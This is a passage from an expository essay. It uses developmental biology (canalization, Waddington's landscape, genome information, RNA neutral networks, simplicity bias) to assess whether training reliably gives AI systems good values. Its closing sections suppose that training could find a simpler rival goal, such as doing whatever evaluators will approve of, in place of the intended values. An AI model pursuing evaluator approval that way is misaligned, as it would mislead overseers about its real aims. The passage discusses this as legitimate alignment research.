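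The size of the improvement is disputed. Thomas Gregor and colleagues measured Bicoid in live embryos and found that it varied by only about 2%, perhaps because their method avoids an error that arises when researchers adjust the microscope separately for each batch of dead embryos. They concluded that Bicoid could place the *hunchback* border on its own. Surkova and colleagues reply that even 2% is twice the variation of the border. They add that at the front edge of a *knirps* region slightly further back, Bicoid varies by about 4% in Gregor's own data, while the edge varies by about 1%. So the gap genes probably reduce variation, but at the *hunchback* border they may halve it rather than cut it by more than three-quarters.

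In *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* (2009), Surkova, Spirov and colleagues examined the attractors of the same model. In the front part of the embryo, each nucleus approaches a point attractor, a fixed combination of gap-gene levels. Behind a bifurcation at 53% of the egg's length, the nuclei instead approach a curve and then drift along it. Differences across the curve shrink. The drift accounts for a forward shift of the gap-gene regions, which biologists had already observed but could not easily explain with fixed points.

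An attractor guarantees only that states converge eventually, and the embryo has about 100 minutes before its cells begin to fold inwards and form layers. But the convergence is fast enough to matter, as the standard deviation of peak *Krüppel* expression among embryos falls by almost half between 47 and 3 minutes before the folding starts.

### The worm's vulva

The six skin cells that can form the vulva of *C. elegans* lie in a row. The nearby anchor cell releases a signal called LIN-3, and the closest of the six receives the most and takes the primary vulval fate. Its two neighbours take the secondary fate, and the remaining three join the surrounding skin. *Predicting Phenotypic Diversity and the Underlying Quantitative Molecular Transitions* describes how the pattern depends on LIN-3 and a second signal that passes between touching cells through a Notch-family receptor. If one of the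 usual three vulval cells is missing, a cell that would normally become skin can take a vulval fate, according to *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*. A wrong pattern can prevent the worm from laying its eggs or mating with males.

A simple threshold would explain some of this system's tolerance for different doses of LIN-3. Suppose a cell takes the primary fate whenever it receives more than an amount T, and each neighbour receives 1/r of what the closest cell receives. Exactly one cell then takes the primary fate as long as the closest cell receives between T and rT. The system could tolerate a fourfold range of doses this way only if the signal fell at least fourfold from the closest cell to its neighbours. Contact signalling can widen the range, because the primary cell makes its neighbours less likely to take the same fate even if they receive more than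 T.

Hareesh and Sinha found a similar benefit in simulations of a row of cells choosing between two fates. When each cell relied on its own state and a graded signal, the row formed a reliable pattern only if the strength of repression was close to the bifurcation, and even then it formed slowly. When neighbouring cells also exchanged signals, a workable pattern formed over a broad range of repression strengths.

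Worm strains differ within this tolerance. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* compares the standard laboratory strain with a wild one called AB1. A marker of the pathway that responds to LIN-3 is about half as active in the laboratory strain, but the cells take the same fates in both. A mutation in the LIN-3 receptor can bring the system close to its limits, and then even genetically identical worms differ in how many cells take a vulval fate.

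### Feedback and matched parameters

The fact that a developing system tolerates a range of variation does not show that it detects and corrects errors. Moghe and colleagues distinguish systems that have feedback from systems in which evolution has matched several parameters to one another.

In the developing mouse lung, feedback regulates how strongly the surface curves. Where the curvature is high, a signalling pathway becomes more active and causes the cells to build up internal fibres, which reduce the curvature. Because the response depends on the curvature, it can in principle correct errors in curvature regardless of their cause.

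The early mouse embryo seems to work differently. About four days after fertilization, it contains a clump of cells next to a fluid-filled cavity. Some of these cells must form a single layer that separates the rest from the fluid. Moghe and colleagues report that the proportion of layer-forming cells is the same in large and small embryos, and that by this stage cells apparently can no longer switch between the two types. But if the clump keeps its shape, its surface grows more slowly than its number of cells. A clump with twice as many cells has twice as many to form the layer but only about 1.6 times the surface to cover, so it has roughly a quarter more than it needs. A clump with half as many cells has about a fifth fewer than it needs. Unusually large and small embryos do have more cells in the wrong place.

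On this account, the layer forms reliably because the proportion of cell types suits the usual size and shape of the clump. Mouse, monkey and human embryos differ in proportion, size and shape, which fits the idea that evolution adjusts the three together. They may also share a cause within a single embryo, since changing one signal, FGF, alters both the proportion of cell types and the shape of the tissue. Such matching is clearer in fly eggs. Within a species, larger eggs receive more of the RNA from which the protein Bicoid is made, so the protein's gradient stretches to fit the egg without anything measuring the result.

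Matched parameters protect against the kinds of variation they evolved to match, but may not protect against others. For example, changing the amount of *bicoid* RNA without changing the egg's size would break the match. Feedback can correct for more kinds of disturbance, as long as they affect the quantity it responds to and do not damage the feedback mechanism. A single test with a missing gene often would not distinguish the two, because both kinds of system can fail when they lose an essential part. Moghe and colleagues therefore recommend varying each parameter in small steps and recording how the rest of the system responds.

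### Where the landscape misleads

In an embryo, signals keep changing the attractors while cells are still moving towards them, whereas the hills in Waddington's landscape keep their shape. The timing of a signal can therefore matter as much as its strength. Kadiyala and colleagues simulated a gene that activates itself and tested three different pulses of a signal. A pulse of medium strength and length switched the gene on permanently, but a short, strong pulse and a long, weak one did not. Cells also produce many of the signals themselves, so one cell's movement through the landscape can reshape the landscape for its neighbours.

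Strictly speaking, the hills may not exist. If a system moves straight downhill on some surface, the effect of a small change in B on the rate of change of A must equal the effect of a small change in A on the rate of change of B. In the two-gene switch, at A = 0.8 and B = 0.2, these effects are −1.6 and −0.4, so no surface over the levels of A and B has slopes that give the switch's direction and speed everywhere. Some genes in vertebrate embryos switch on and off rhythmically as the body's segments form, and such cycles are even harder to fit, because a ball cannot roll downhill all the way around a loop.

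Attractors and basins do not depend on such a surface, so the explanations above still hold without it. The picture can also be accurate in some cases. *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis* (Claussen, Brauns and Streichan, 2025) describes work by David Rand and colleagues showing that two-dimensional landscapes can faithfully represent many choices among three cell fates. Other researchers have used this approach to predict how mouse stem cells respond to signals as they turn into different tissues.

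An attractor can also stabilize an abnormal outcome as firmly as a normal one. Claussen and colleagues cite homeotic mutations, in which a change to one gene leads cells to build a well-formed structure in the wrong place, such as a leg where a fly's antenna should be. Similarly, fly embryos with very little Bicoid have a badly abnormal body plan, but their cells still settle into familiar states. *A gene expression atlas of a bicoid-depleted Drosophila embryo reveals early canalization* reports that every combination of gap-gene activity in these embryos also occurs in normal ones. Two later genes, whose stripes at first overlap heavily, still separate into distinct regions.

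The normal outcome need not have the largest basin, either. A well-known Boolean model describes the genes that maintain the boundaries between a fly's segments. The model has four cells, with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible combined states and ten attractors. Marques-Pita and Rocha cite an early estimate that only about 6 × 10¹¹ of these states, or one in 120,000, lead to the normal pattern, while about 90% lead to a pattern found in mutants with abnormally broad stripes. Their own analysis suggests that the normal basin is larger. But if the estimate is roughly right, a random starting state would almost never produce a normal fly. Real embryos reach the normal pattern because earlier steps, including those controlled by the gap genes, put the starting state inside that pattern's small basin.

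## Where the information for building a body resides

The genome is the obvious place to look for whatever sets up those earlier steps, and its capacity can be calculated from its length. Each position in DNA holds one of four possible base pairs, so specifying it takes two bits. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, counted 3,054,815,472 base pairs in the 22 ordinary chromosomes and the X. The Y chromosome brings the total to about 3.1 billion, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. People have two copies of most chromosomes, but the copies are nearly identical, so listing their differences would add only about 10 megabytes.

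Much of this sequence probably does little. Selection removes harmful mutations, so important stretches change unusually slowly as species diverge. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) bases the figure in its title on this kind of evidence. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 species and puts the share at about 13%, with the strongest signs of constraint in 3.5% of the genome. These estimates correspond to between 25 and 100 megabytes. They could be too low, because comparisons of distant species miss stretches that matter only in humans, or too high, because some bases within important stretches could change without effect.

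A list of the type and location of a person's cells would hold far more information than the genome can. A person has about 7 trillion cells, not counting red blood cells and platelets. For each cell, it takes about 9 bits to name one of 400 types, and about 46 more to give a location to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre in a 70-litre body. The whole list would fill about 48 terabytes, roughly 60,000 times the capacity of the genome. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes the genome as a bottleneck, too small to specify the number, position and type of every cell.

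### Short programs with long outputs

It doesn't follow that something else must supply the missing terabytes. The first billion digits of π look patternless, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them all. The small-target argument's measure of information content, the length of the shortest program, is called Kolmogorov complexity. In symbols,

K(x) = the length of the shortest p such that U(p) = x,

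where p is a program and U is the computer that runs it. No general method can find the shortest program. In practice, a program that works shows only that the complexity is no greater than its own length.

Bodies contain many regularities that a short rule could produce. Human airways divide about 23 times between the windpipe and the air sacs. If every branch splits in two each time, repeating this step 23 times produces more than 8 million branches without a separate instruction for each one.

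A full list for one person would still compress badly, because chance determines much of the detail and random detail has no short description. But embryos do not reproduce that detail. Even identical twins differ in the positions of individual cells, and a liver works equally well if two neighbouring liver cells swap places. The genome therefore has to account only for the features that recur from one body to the next, and describing those might take far less than 48 terabytes.

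### Blueprint, program, recipe or generative model

DNA differs from a blueprint in that its parts don't correspond to parts of the finished structure. No stretch of DNA corresponds to the left thumb, for example. Mitchell and Cheney add that a blueprint shows the finished object without explaining how to build it, and allows little of the variation that appears even among genetically identical animals.

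Ernst Mayr and, separately, François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the idea of a genetic program in 1961. This idea suits the airways better, since a program specifies steps rather than a result. But "genetic program" can mean either the regular sequence of steps that biologists observe in embryos or a set of coded instructions that supposedly causes it, and observing the sequence is not evidence that the instructions exist. DNA does not list, in order, the steps for making a hand. The same genes act in many tissues, and their effects depend on which proteins are already there.

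A recipe leaves more to physics. The cook combines the ingredients and sets the temperature, the chemistry of baking produces the cake, and no two cakes come out identical. Mitchell and Cheney find this comparison closer to the truth but too vague to turn into a model.

They propose instead that the genome encodes a generative model, analogous to a machine-learning system called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each training image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder expands the list back into an image. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. Because the list is too short to record every pixel, the system must capture regularities, such as what horses generally look like. It also represents each image by a range of likely values rather than exact ones, so random draws from these ranges produce new images of horses instead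 of copies.

In the analogy, evolution is the encoder and development is the decoder. The latent variables are DNA sequences, which determine the structure of proteins and how strongly regulatory proteins bind to particular sites. Together these shape an energy landscape much like Waddington's epigenetic landscape. In 1957 Waddington drew his landscape as a surface pulled into shape by ropes underneath. Each rope ran to a peg that represented a gene, with many genes pulling on any one spot and a single gene able to pull on several.

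The proposal could explain how breeders can change one trait even though most genes affect many. In certain combinations, variants' effects on that trait may add up while their other effects cancel out. Similarly, users of some face generators can alter a face's age or add glasses without changing much else, although no single latent variable controls either feature.

Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge several differences between autoencoders and organisms. Engineers train each autoencoder from scratch, but an organism inherits the result of its ancestors' evolution. An embryo also has to build its own decoder as it develops, because each new type of cell changes which parts of the genome are active. Selection is also only loosely comparable to training, since an autoencoder learns from the measured difference between its output and a target, while selection depends only on which organisms reproduce.

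They suggest that the energy landscape may be a formally correct description rather than a metaphor. That goes too far as a general claim, since even the two-gene switch does not fit such a landscape exactly. A standard autoencoder's decoder also does not settle into a valley, because it computes the image in a single pass.

The analogy is also unclear about where the information resides. An autoencoder may describe an image with a few hundred latent variables, but its decoder has millions of adjustable weights, which hold most of what the system has learned about horses. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome both to the latent variables and to the weights. If the genome is like the latent variables, most of the information would lie in the cell that decodes it, whereas if it is like the weights, the genome is itself a large part of the decoder. Most of what the proposal explains was already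 known, so for now it organizes the facts better than the older metaphors do but has not yet been shown to succeed as a theory.

### What the egg and its surroundings supply

Because an embryo's cells share the same DNA, the sequence alone cannot make the front of an animal differ from the back. In the fly, *bicoid* RNA from the mother marks the front. Mammalian embryos seem to start without such a marker. Their cells look alike until the eight-cell stage, when differences emerge through interactions between the cells, possibly by amplifying small random inequalities. In *Marr's three levels for embryonic development*, Brückner and Tkačik (2025) call development like the fly's instructed and development like the mammal's self-organized, and they expect most real cases to combine the two. A self-organized pattern depends on the starting conditions, the conditions at the tissue's edges and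 the rules by which cells interact. No theory yet predicts how much information the rules can generate.

The egg also supplies the proteins that copy and express DNA, and the packaging that leaves some stretches of it accessible and others closed. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the parents' genomes directed the production of these materials. That is a good reason to give DNA a special role, but those genomes, too, could act only inside working cells. A human genome can't build anything on its own, so each generation inherits a functioning cell along with the sequence.

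Physical laws determine much of a body's structure without any encoding. Proteins fold according to their chemistry. Moghe and colleagues note that many tissues are arranged like foams because that arrangement minimizes surface-tension energy, whatever the biological mechanism.

Quail embryos show how physics can replace a genetic instruction. The early embryo is a flat disc, and a single line on it, the primitive streak, marks the future body axis. Claussen and colleagues describe work by Caldarelli and colleagues on why only one streak forms. Contraction at the disc's margin reinforces itself locally, but it also creates tension that spreads rapidly around the margin and inhibits contraction elsewhere, so one streak prevents others from forming. Cutting the disc in half interrupts the tension, and each half then develops into a correctly proportioned embryo. Genes encode the proteins that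 contract and respond to tension, but no gene needs to specify that there should be one streak.

The surroundings also contribute. A womb provides warmth, oxygen and food within narrow limits, and development relies on all three. Our distant ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, presumably because their diet contained plenty of it. The genome no longer carries working instructions for making the vitamin, but bodies still develop normally as long as the diet supplies it.

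### Positional information, in bits

Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells adopt different fates depending on the local concentration of a morphogen, a signal that fades with distance from its source. Positional information is the information about a cell's location contained in that concentration. *Dynamics of positional information in the vertebrate neural tube* describes how signals from two opposite edges of the tissue that becomes the spinal cord help divide it into 11 domains. Specifying one of these domains takes at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

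Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured this quantity for the fly's gap genes. They defined it as the average reduction in uncertainty about a cell's position once the expression level is known. If the remaining error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, in an embryo of length L, the information is

I = log₂(L / 4.13σ),

where 4.13 is √(2πe), a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. An error of 1% of the embryo's length leaves log₂(100/4.13), or about 4.6 bits, enough to distinguish some 24 positions.

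Single gap genes carried between 1.75 bits (*knirps*) and 2.26 bits (*hunchback*) of information about a cell's position. A gene that was only on or off could carry at most one bit, so the intermediate levels must be fairly reproducible from embryo to embryo. Four gap genes together located a cell to within about 1% of the embryo's length. Dubuis and colleagues put their joint information at 4.6 to 5 bits, and *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* gives 4.2. Both estimates are well below 7.8 bits, the sum for the four genes measured separately, because their information overlaps.

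Even a positional error of 1% of the embryo's length is too large for every row of cells to have its own identity. The embryo has about 74 rows from front to back, spaced 1.35% of its length apart, and identifying one row takes about 6.2 bits of information. McGough, Casademunt and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the last bits of positional information*, put the shortfall in information at 1.4 bits per cell. If the errors in different cells were independent, about 16% of neighbouring pairs would receive signals in the wrong order.

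The errors are correlated. If a whole stretch of the embryo shifts by the same amount, its cells keep their order even though each has the wrong absolute position. McGough and colleagues calculated that the shortfall would disappear if the correlation between errors faded over about 13 rows. At that rate, fewer than one neighbouring pair in 4,000 would be out of order. They examined 109 embryos and found that the stripes of three later genes shift together, with correlations strong enough to close that gap to within about 2%.

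The number of bits also depends on which signals a cell can use. Erez, Friedman and Nitzan (2026), in *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification*, calculated that the gap-gene levels in a single cell provide 4.4 ± 0.5 bits. Adding the levels in neighbouring cells raised this to 7.0 bits, more than the 6.5 bits they consider necessary to specify a unique position. The molecules in the embryo are the same in both calculations. It is unknown whether cells use their neighbours' levels this way.

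Cells do generally seem to make good use of the gap genes. Claussen and colleagues describe a model by Petkova and colleagues that optimally estimates position from the levels of all four gap genes. After fitting it to normal embryos, Petkova and colleagues correctly predicted the later gene stripes in six kinds of mutant with altered maternal signals. But *Optimization and variability can coexist* points out that any real mechanism for responding to gap gene levels adds its own noise, and that a mechanism distinguishing only on from off would lose much of the information.

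### Complexity against reproducibility

Brückner and Tkačik (2023), in *Information content and optimization of self-organized developmental systems*, express the conflict between varied patterns and reproducible ones as a difference between two entropies, which are measures of variety in bits. The first, S_pat, is the variety of cell fates when cells from all embryos are pooled. The second, S_rep, is the variety of whole patterns across embryos, divided by the number of cells. A good developmental system makes the first large and the second small, so its score is

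U = S_pat − S_rep.

With four possible fates, U can be at most 2 bits:

| Outcome in embryos of 100 cells | S_pat | S_rep | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell has the same fate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each cell takes one of four fates at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Every embryo has the same four equal stripes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half the embryos have the stripes in a different order | 2 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

A uniform sheet of cells is perfectly reproducible but has no pattern, while a random mixture contains every fate in an arrangement that differs each time. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, since a species with two body plans scores almost as high as a species with one. The measure also doesn't account for complexity, so four plain stripes score as high as any intricate layout that uses the same fates equally often. Brückner and Tkačik considered adding a term for complexity, but Kolmogorov complexity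 is uncomputable in most cases.

They applied the score to a simulated tissue in which one diffusing substance promotes a pattern and another inhibits it. When embryos differed little in how fast they produced the first substance, the best settings gave a single body plan. With more variation, the best settings made the pattern stronger but let embryos settle into two or more different plans. The more fates the pattern had, the less variation it took for this to happen.

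Brückner and Tkačik raised this limit in a simulation by adding a third substance that adjusts how cells respond. The substance diffuses very quickly, so its level tracks the overall strength of the pattern. This one addition was enough for the simulated system to reliably form a single body plan despite much more variation.

### Counting bits relative to a machine

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on machinery, because it is defined relative to a particular computer U. Changing the computer changes the complexity by at most the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. For long outputs and ordinary computers, this hardly matters. But the "computer" that runs a genome is a living egg in suitable surroundings, and a program that made an ordinary computer imitate it would have to describe the chemistry of a cell. Nobody knows how long that program would be, and it could be longer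 than the genome.

So 775 megabytes is a limit only on what the DNA sequence contributes, given a human egg, a womb and the laws of physics. Building a body without these could take more information. The same qualification applies to the claim that genome size caps the complexity of human values, even if we grant that genes specify values.

It also affects the second premise of the small-target argument, that a complex target takes many bits to specify. How many bits a process has to get right depends on what its machinery already supplies, so the target's complexity alone doesn't determine the number. For a genome, the number is even smaller than the count of functional bases suggests, because many different sequences produce the same body.

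## Neutral networks and the size of a target

When many genotypes produce the same phenotype, a process that has to find one of them needs to get fewer bits right than the genotype contains. Suppose there are N possible genotypes, of which N(x) produce the phenotype x. The size of the target is then the share N(x)/N, and its cost in bits is

cost(x) = −log₂(N(x)/N).

A target that takes up half of all genotypes takes one bit to specify, and each further halving adds another bit. A process that draws genotypes at random needs N/N(x) attempts on average to hit the target. The definition also works for systems with continuous parameters, such as neural networks, if the target is measured by its share of the parameter space's volume instead of its share of the number of genotypes.

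Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the genetic code specifies each amino acid with a codon, which is three successive bases of DNA. Of the 64 possible codons, six specify leucine and only one, ATG, specifies methionine. A random codon therefore has a 6 in 64 chance of giving leucine and a 1 in 64 chance of giving methionine, so it takes 3.4 bits to specify leucine and 6 bits to specify methionine.

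The larger target also tolerates mutation better. Changing one base can turn a codon into any of nine others. Four of the nine changes to the codon CTG still give leucine, while none of the nine changes to ATG gives methionine. This tolerance depends on how the codons are arranged as well as how many there are. If leucine's codons lay at random places in the code, fewer than one of the nine changes would give leucine on average. Serine also has six codons, so specifying it takes the same 3.4 bits, but its codons form a group of four and a group of two, and no single mutation leads from one group to the other.

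A phenotype's neutral set is all the genotypes that produce it. A neutral network is a group of genotypes within that set linked by single mutations. Leucine's six codons form one neutral network, while serine's six form two.

### Folding RNA

Most of what biologists know about neutral networks comes from RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of bases, and it folds back on itself as G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. Researchers treat the sequence of bases as the genotype and the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, as the phenotype. This phenotype is far simpler than a body, but a computer can predict it from the sequence, so researchers can examine millions of genotypes.

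Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1993), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, found that a few structures are common and many are rare. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports, for example, that for 30-base sequences containing only G and C, about 10% of the structures account for over 93% of the sequences.

Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, estimated how many sequences fold into the same structure as a given natural RNA. For 38 molecules of 50 bases, the median was about 9 × 10²¹ sequences, or one in 140 million of all possible sequences. Specifying such a structure therefore takes 27 of the 100 bits in a 50-base sequence. Random draws would hit the structure too rarely to measure its share, so Jörg and colleagues estimated what share of sequences fold into something roughly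 like the target structure, then what share of those come slightly closer, and so on, and multiplied the shares together.

A small target can still be close by. Schuster and colleagues found that the sequences for a given structure are scattered at random among all possible sequences, and that every common structure is within a few mutations of any starting sequence. Schuster and Fontana call this shape space covering. If one in 140 million sequences has the median structure, then about four of the roughly 530 million sequences within five mutations of any 50-base sequence should have it. A blind search would still have to test about 140 million sequences on average, so Schuster and colleagues' conclusion that evolution "could hardly miss" a suitable structure is too strong for such a search. Selection can shorten the search if partly right structures are already useful.

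### Drifting without losing function

A population can move along a neutral network one mutation at a time while its members keep the same structure. How easily it does so depends on mutational robustness, the share of single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. Across 82 natural RNA structures of 30 to 50 bases, Jörg and colleagues found an average robustness between 23% and 52%, even though the sizes of the neutral sets differed by a factor of more than 10¹⁴.

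A simple model explains why robustness varies so much less than size. In this model, m of a sequence's L bases can vary freely and the rest are fixed. The neutral set then has 4^m members, and a random mutation is neutral with probability m/L. Adding one free base quadruples the size of the set but raises robustness by only 1/L. For the median 50-base structure, the model gives a robustness of about 73%, which is clearly too high. Much of the error probably comes from paired bases, which can often change together when neither can change alone.

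Pairing also breaks up the networks. Single mutations can turn a G–C pair into G–U and then into A–U without breaking the pair, but turning G–C into C–G without breaking it requires changing both bases at once. Each pair is therefore stuck in one of two orientations, and a structure with ten pairs can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate networks. *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* (2011) reports that most of the neutral sets Jörg and colleagues studied are disconnected, though Jörg's team had thought they were almost always connected. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* (2011), Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues folded all 16.8 million sequences of 12 bases and found 57 structures divided among 645 networks. Networks for the same structure can differ considerably in robustness and in which other structures lie next to them, so a population's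 prospects depend on which network it starts in.

Andreas Wagner showed in 2008 that robustness hinders evolution for individual sequences but not for structures. A sequence whose mutations change nothing has no new structures within reach. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* offers a geometric explanation for why structures differ, in which a more robust structure has a larger network that spreads further and borders on more kinds of structure. A 50-base sequence has 150 single mutations. Raising its robustness from 40% to 50% removes 15 chances of finding something new, but a network with a million times as many members more than makes up for the loss. A population that drifts through such a network accumulates cryptic genetic variation, as Waddington's flies had. Wagner's result describes how the space of sequences is arranged,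 but a real population may be too small or too short-lived to explore much of it.

### Simplicity bias

Common structures also tend to be simple. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) explains this with an argument about codes. Given the rule that turns genotypes into phenotypes, one can list every phenotype x with the probability P(x) that a random genotype produces it. One can then give each phenotype a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so that common phenotypes get short codes. The rule and the code together fully describe the phenotype. If the rule is simple, a common phenotype therefore has a short description, which means that it is simple.

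Dingle and colleagues estimated a phenotype's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), from how far a compression program can shrink a description of x. They proposed that for many systems

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the system. Taking logarithms gives

cost(x) ≥ aK(x) + b,

so complex targets are small. This supports the second premise of the small-target argument, at least for random sampling in systems that obey the bound.

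For RNA of 55 bases, a is about 0.32, so ten extra bits of complexity lower the maximum probability about ninefold. The bound fitted this case well, and also fitted a model of a daily biological clock with 15 adjustable parameters. But it is only an upper limit, so a simple output may still be rare. Jörg and colleagues mention the hairpin, a plain stem with a loop at the end, which is rare because many of its bases have to pair. Complex outputs may also be more likely in total than simple ones, because there are many more of them.

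The bound can fail if the rule is complicated. Dingle and colleagues used a grid of 1,024 random entries, each either 1 or −1, to turn one string of 32 bits into another. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the grid's random entries determined which were common. This matters for embryos because their rule includes the chemistry of a living egg. If a body has a fairly short description given that egg, the bound would allow it to be a large target. Nobody has measured what share of possible genomes would produce a normal animal.

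### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues looked for simplicity bias in protein complexes, which form when several protein molecules stick together. They measured complexity by the number of different contact surfaces a complex needs. Among 34,287 known complexes, the most common arrangements needed few different contact surfaces and were highly symmetric.

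They then simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble from square tiles, with a genome that determines which edges stick together. All 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles were equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Selection favoured shapes with 16 tiles but could not have favoured symmetry. Symmetric shapes were common because mutation produced them far more often, since a genome can build them by reusing one instruction for several parts.

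The simulation makes mutation bias a plausible explanation for the symmetry of real proteins, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from selection. The evidence from RNA is more direct, because researchers can compare natural molecules with random sequences. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) cites a study that grouped structures of 126 bases into about 10¹² broad shapes. Natural RNAs had only 68 of these shapes, all among the 96 most common in random sequences. Selection still determined which sequences survived, but only from the small fraction of shapes that mutation often produced.

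Martin and colleagues also studied Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", a toy model of body form that generates branching drawings from nine whole numbers. They drew all 46 million combinations within a fixed range and found the same bias towards simple drawings. In simulated populations, a common drawing often spread before a fitter but rarer one because the common one appeared first. Johnston and colleagues caution that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect and that already vary a lot within a population. Many features of animal bodies are traits like this, so the RNA results may not apply to them.

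### The same bias in neural networks

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies this reasoning to neural networks. A network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take the place of the genotype, and the function the network computes takes the place of the phenotype.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias toward simple functions in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. The probability of getting a particular function of complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K). The number of functions of complexity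 K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends nearly cancelled, and the networks produced functions of each level of complexity about equally often.

Next, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and choosing one at random would do no better on the test than guessing. The trained networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple, but did poorly when it was very complex.

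Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. These networks still learned the training set perfectly but made many more test errors when the target was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that training usually found one of them.

Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from their random draws with the error rates of different functions, and the resulting prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. They saw similar patterns in networks that classify small images, though those networks were too large for the full calculation. They expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces. The experiment explains why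 networks can learn simple rules from limited data, but it did not measure anything as complex as a set of values.

### From size to reliability

The chance of hitting a target depends on its share of the space. The median RNA structure has 9 × 10²¹ sequences that fold into it, yet random draws almost always miss it. So although an enormous number of parameter settings would give a network good values, just as an enormous number of genomes would produce a normal body, that number alone doesn't show that training would reliably produce those values. If good values are complex relative to the network that has to learn them, simplicity bias makes their share smaller still.

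Training favours settings that fit the data rather than drawing from the whole space, and the data can exclude most of the alternatives. The outcome then depends on how many of the remaining settings have good values and how many fit the data without them.

A target may also be hard to reach despite having a large share, or easy to reach despite having a small one. Dawkins once found an insect-like biomorph and later struggled to find it again. Martin and colleagues confirmed that short routes to it exist, though these are a tiny fraction of all possible routes. By contrast, fly embryos reliably reach their segment pattern even though its basin of attraction may be tiny. In Mingard and colleagues' small networks, share was a good guide to what training would find. It may be a worse guide for a language model trained in several stages, each starting where the last ended.

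### A simpler rival

The most serious difficulty is that something simpler than the intended outcome may fit the data nearly as well and take up more of the space. This happened in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, where the function networks learned most often was typically simpler than the one that generated the data.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, raise this possibility for AI systems that are supposed to learn human values. They compare two solutions that training might find. One is complex and does what people want, while the other is simpler and fits the data slightly less well. A result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how such models learn, gives the odds between them. Leaving out smaller terms,

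log(odds in favour of the simple solution) ≈ C log n − En,

where n is the number of training examples, E is the simple solution's extra error per example, and C is the difference in complexity. Complexity here means roughly how fast the volume of suitable parameter settings shrinks as the standard of accuracy rises. It is lower for solutions in broad basins, where many nearby settings work almost equally well.

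Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 50 and E is 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the first term is about 460 and the second is 100, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly favoured. The two terms are equal at about 54,500 examples, and by 100,000 the complex solution is favoured just as clearly. Enough data will eventually favour the intended solution, but the amount needed may be very large if the rival makes few extra errors.

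That is still the favourable case, because the data distinguish the two solutions. If the rival differs from the intended solution only on kinds of examples not used in training, E is zero. The odds in its favour then grow as n^C, so more data of the same kind make the rival more likely. Developers would have to add examples on which the two solutions behave differently, which requires some idea of what the rival is.

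The formula describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas training follows a single path through them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which the two agreed in one respect. Small networks resembling language models, trained on a statistical task, first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex and accurate one, as the theory predicts for growing amounts of data. The simple solution was a general method, while the complex one relied on memorizing the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour either the better or the worse solution.

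It would favour bad values if they were simpler to learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think they may be, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rough heuristic could fit most of the training data with fewer effective parameters. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes a similar point about machine learning in general, that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features of the training data and tend to fail when conditions change.

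On the other hand, a network that has learned from human writing may already represent much of what people value. Acting on those values might then take little additional complexity, just as a genome needs no instructions for what the egg supplies. But a rival goal such as "do whatever the evaluators will approve of" could draw on the same knowledge, so the total complexity of human values does not determine which of the two goals is simpler.

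If a network ends up in a broad basin around good values, small changes to its parameters would leave its behaviour on familiar inputs much the same, as neutral mutations leave an RNA structure unchanged, but its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could still be bad. Similarly, a genome may tolerate many mutations, but that tolerance alone does not enable an embryo to repair a wound or replace a cell that dies at the wrong moment.

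## Repair of errors in embryos and growing bodies

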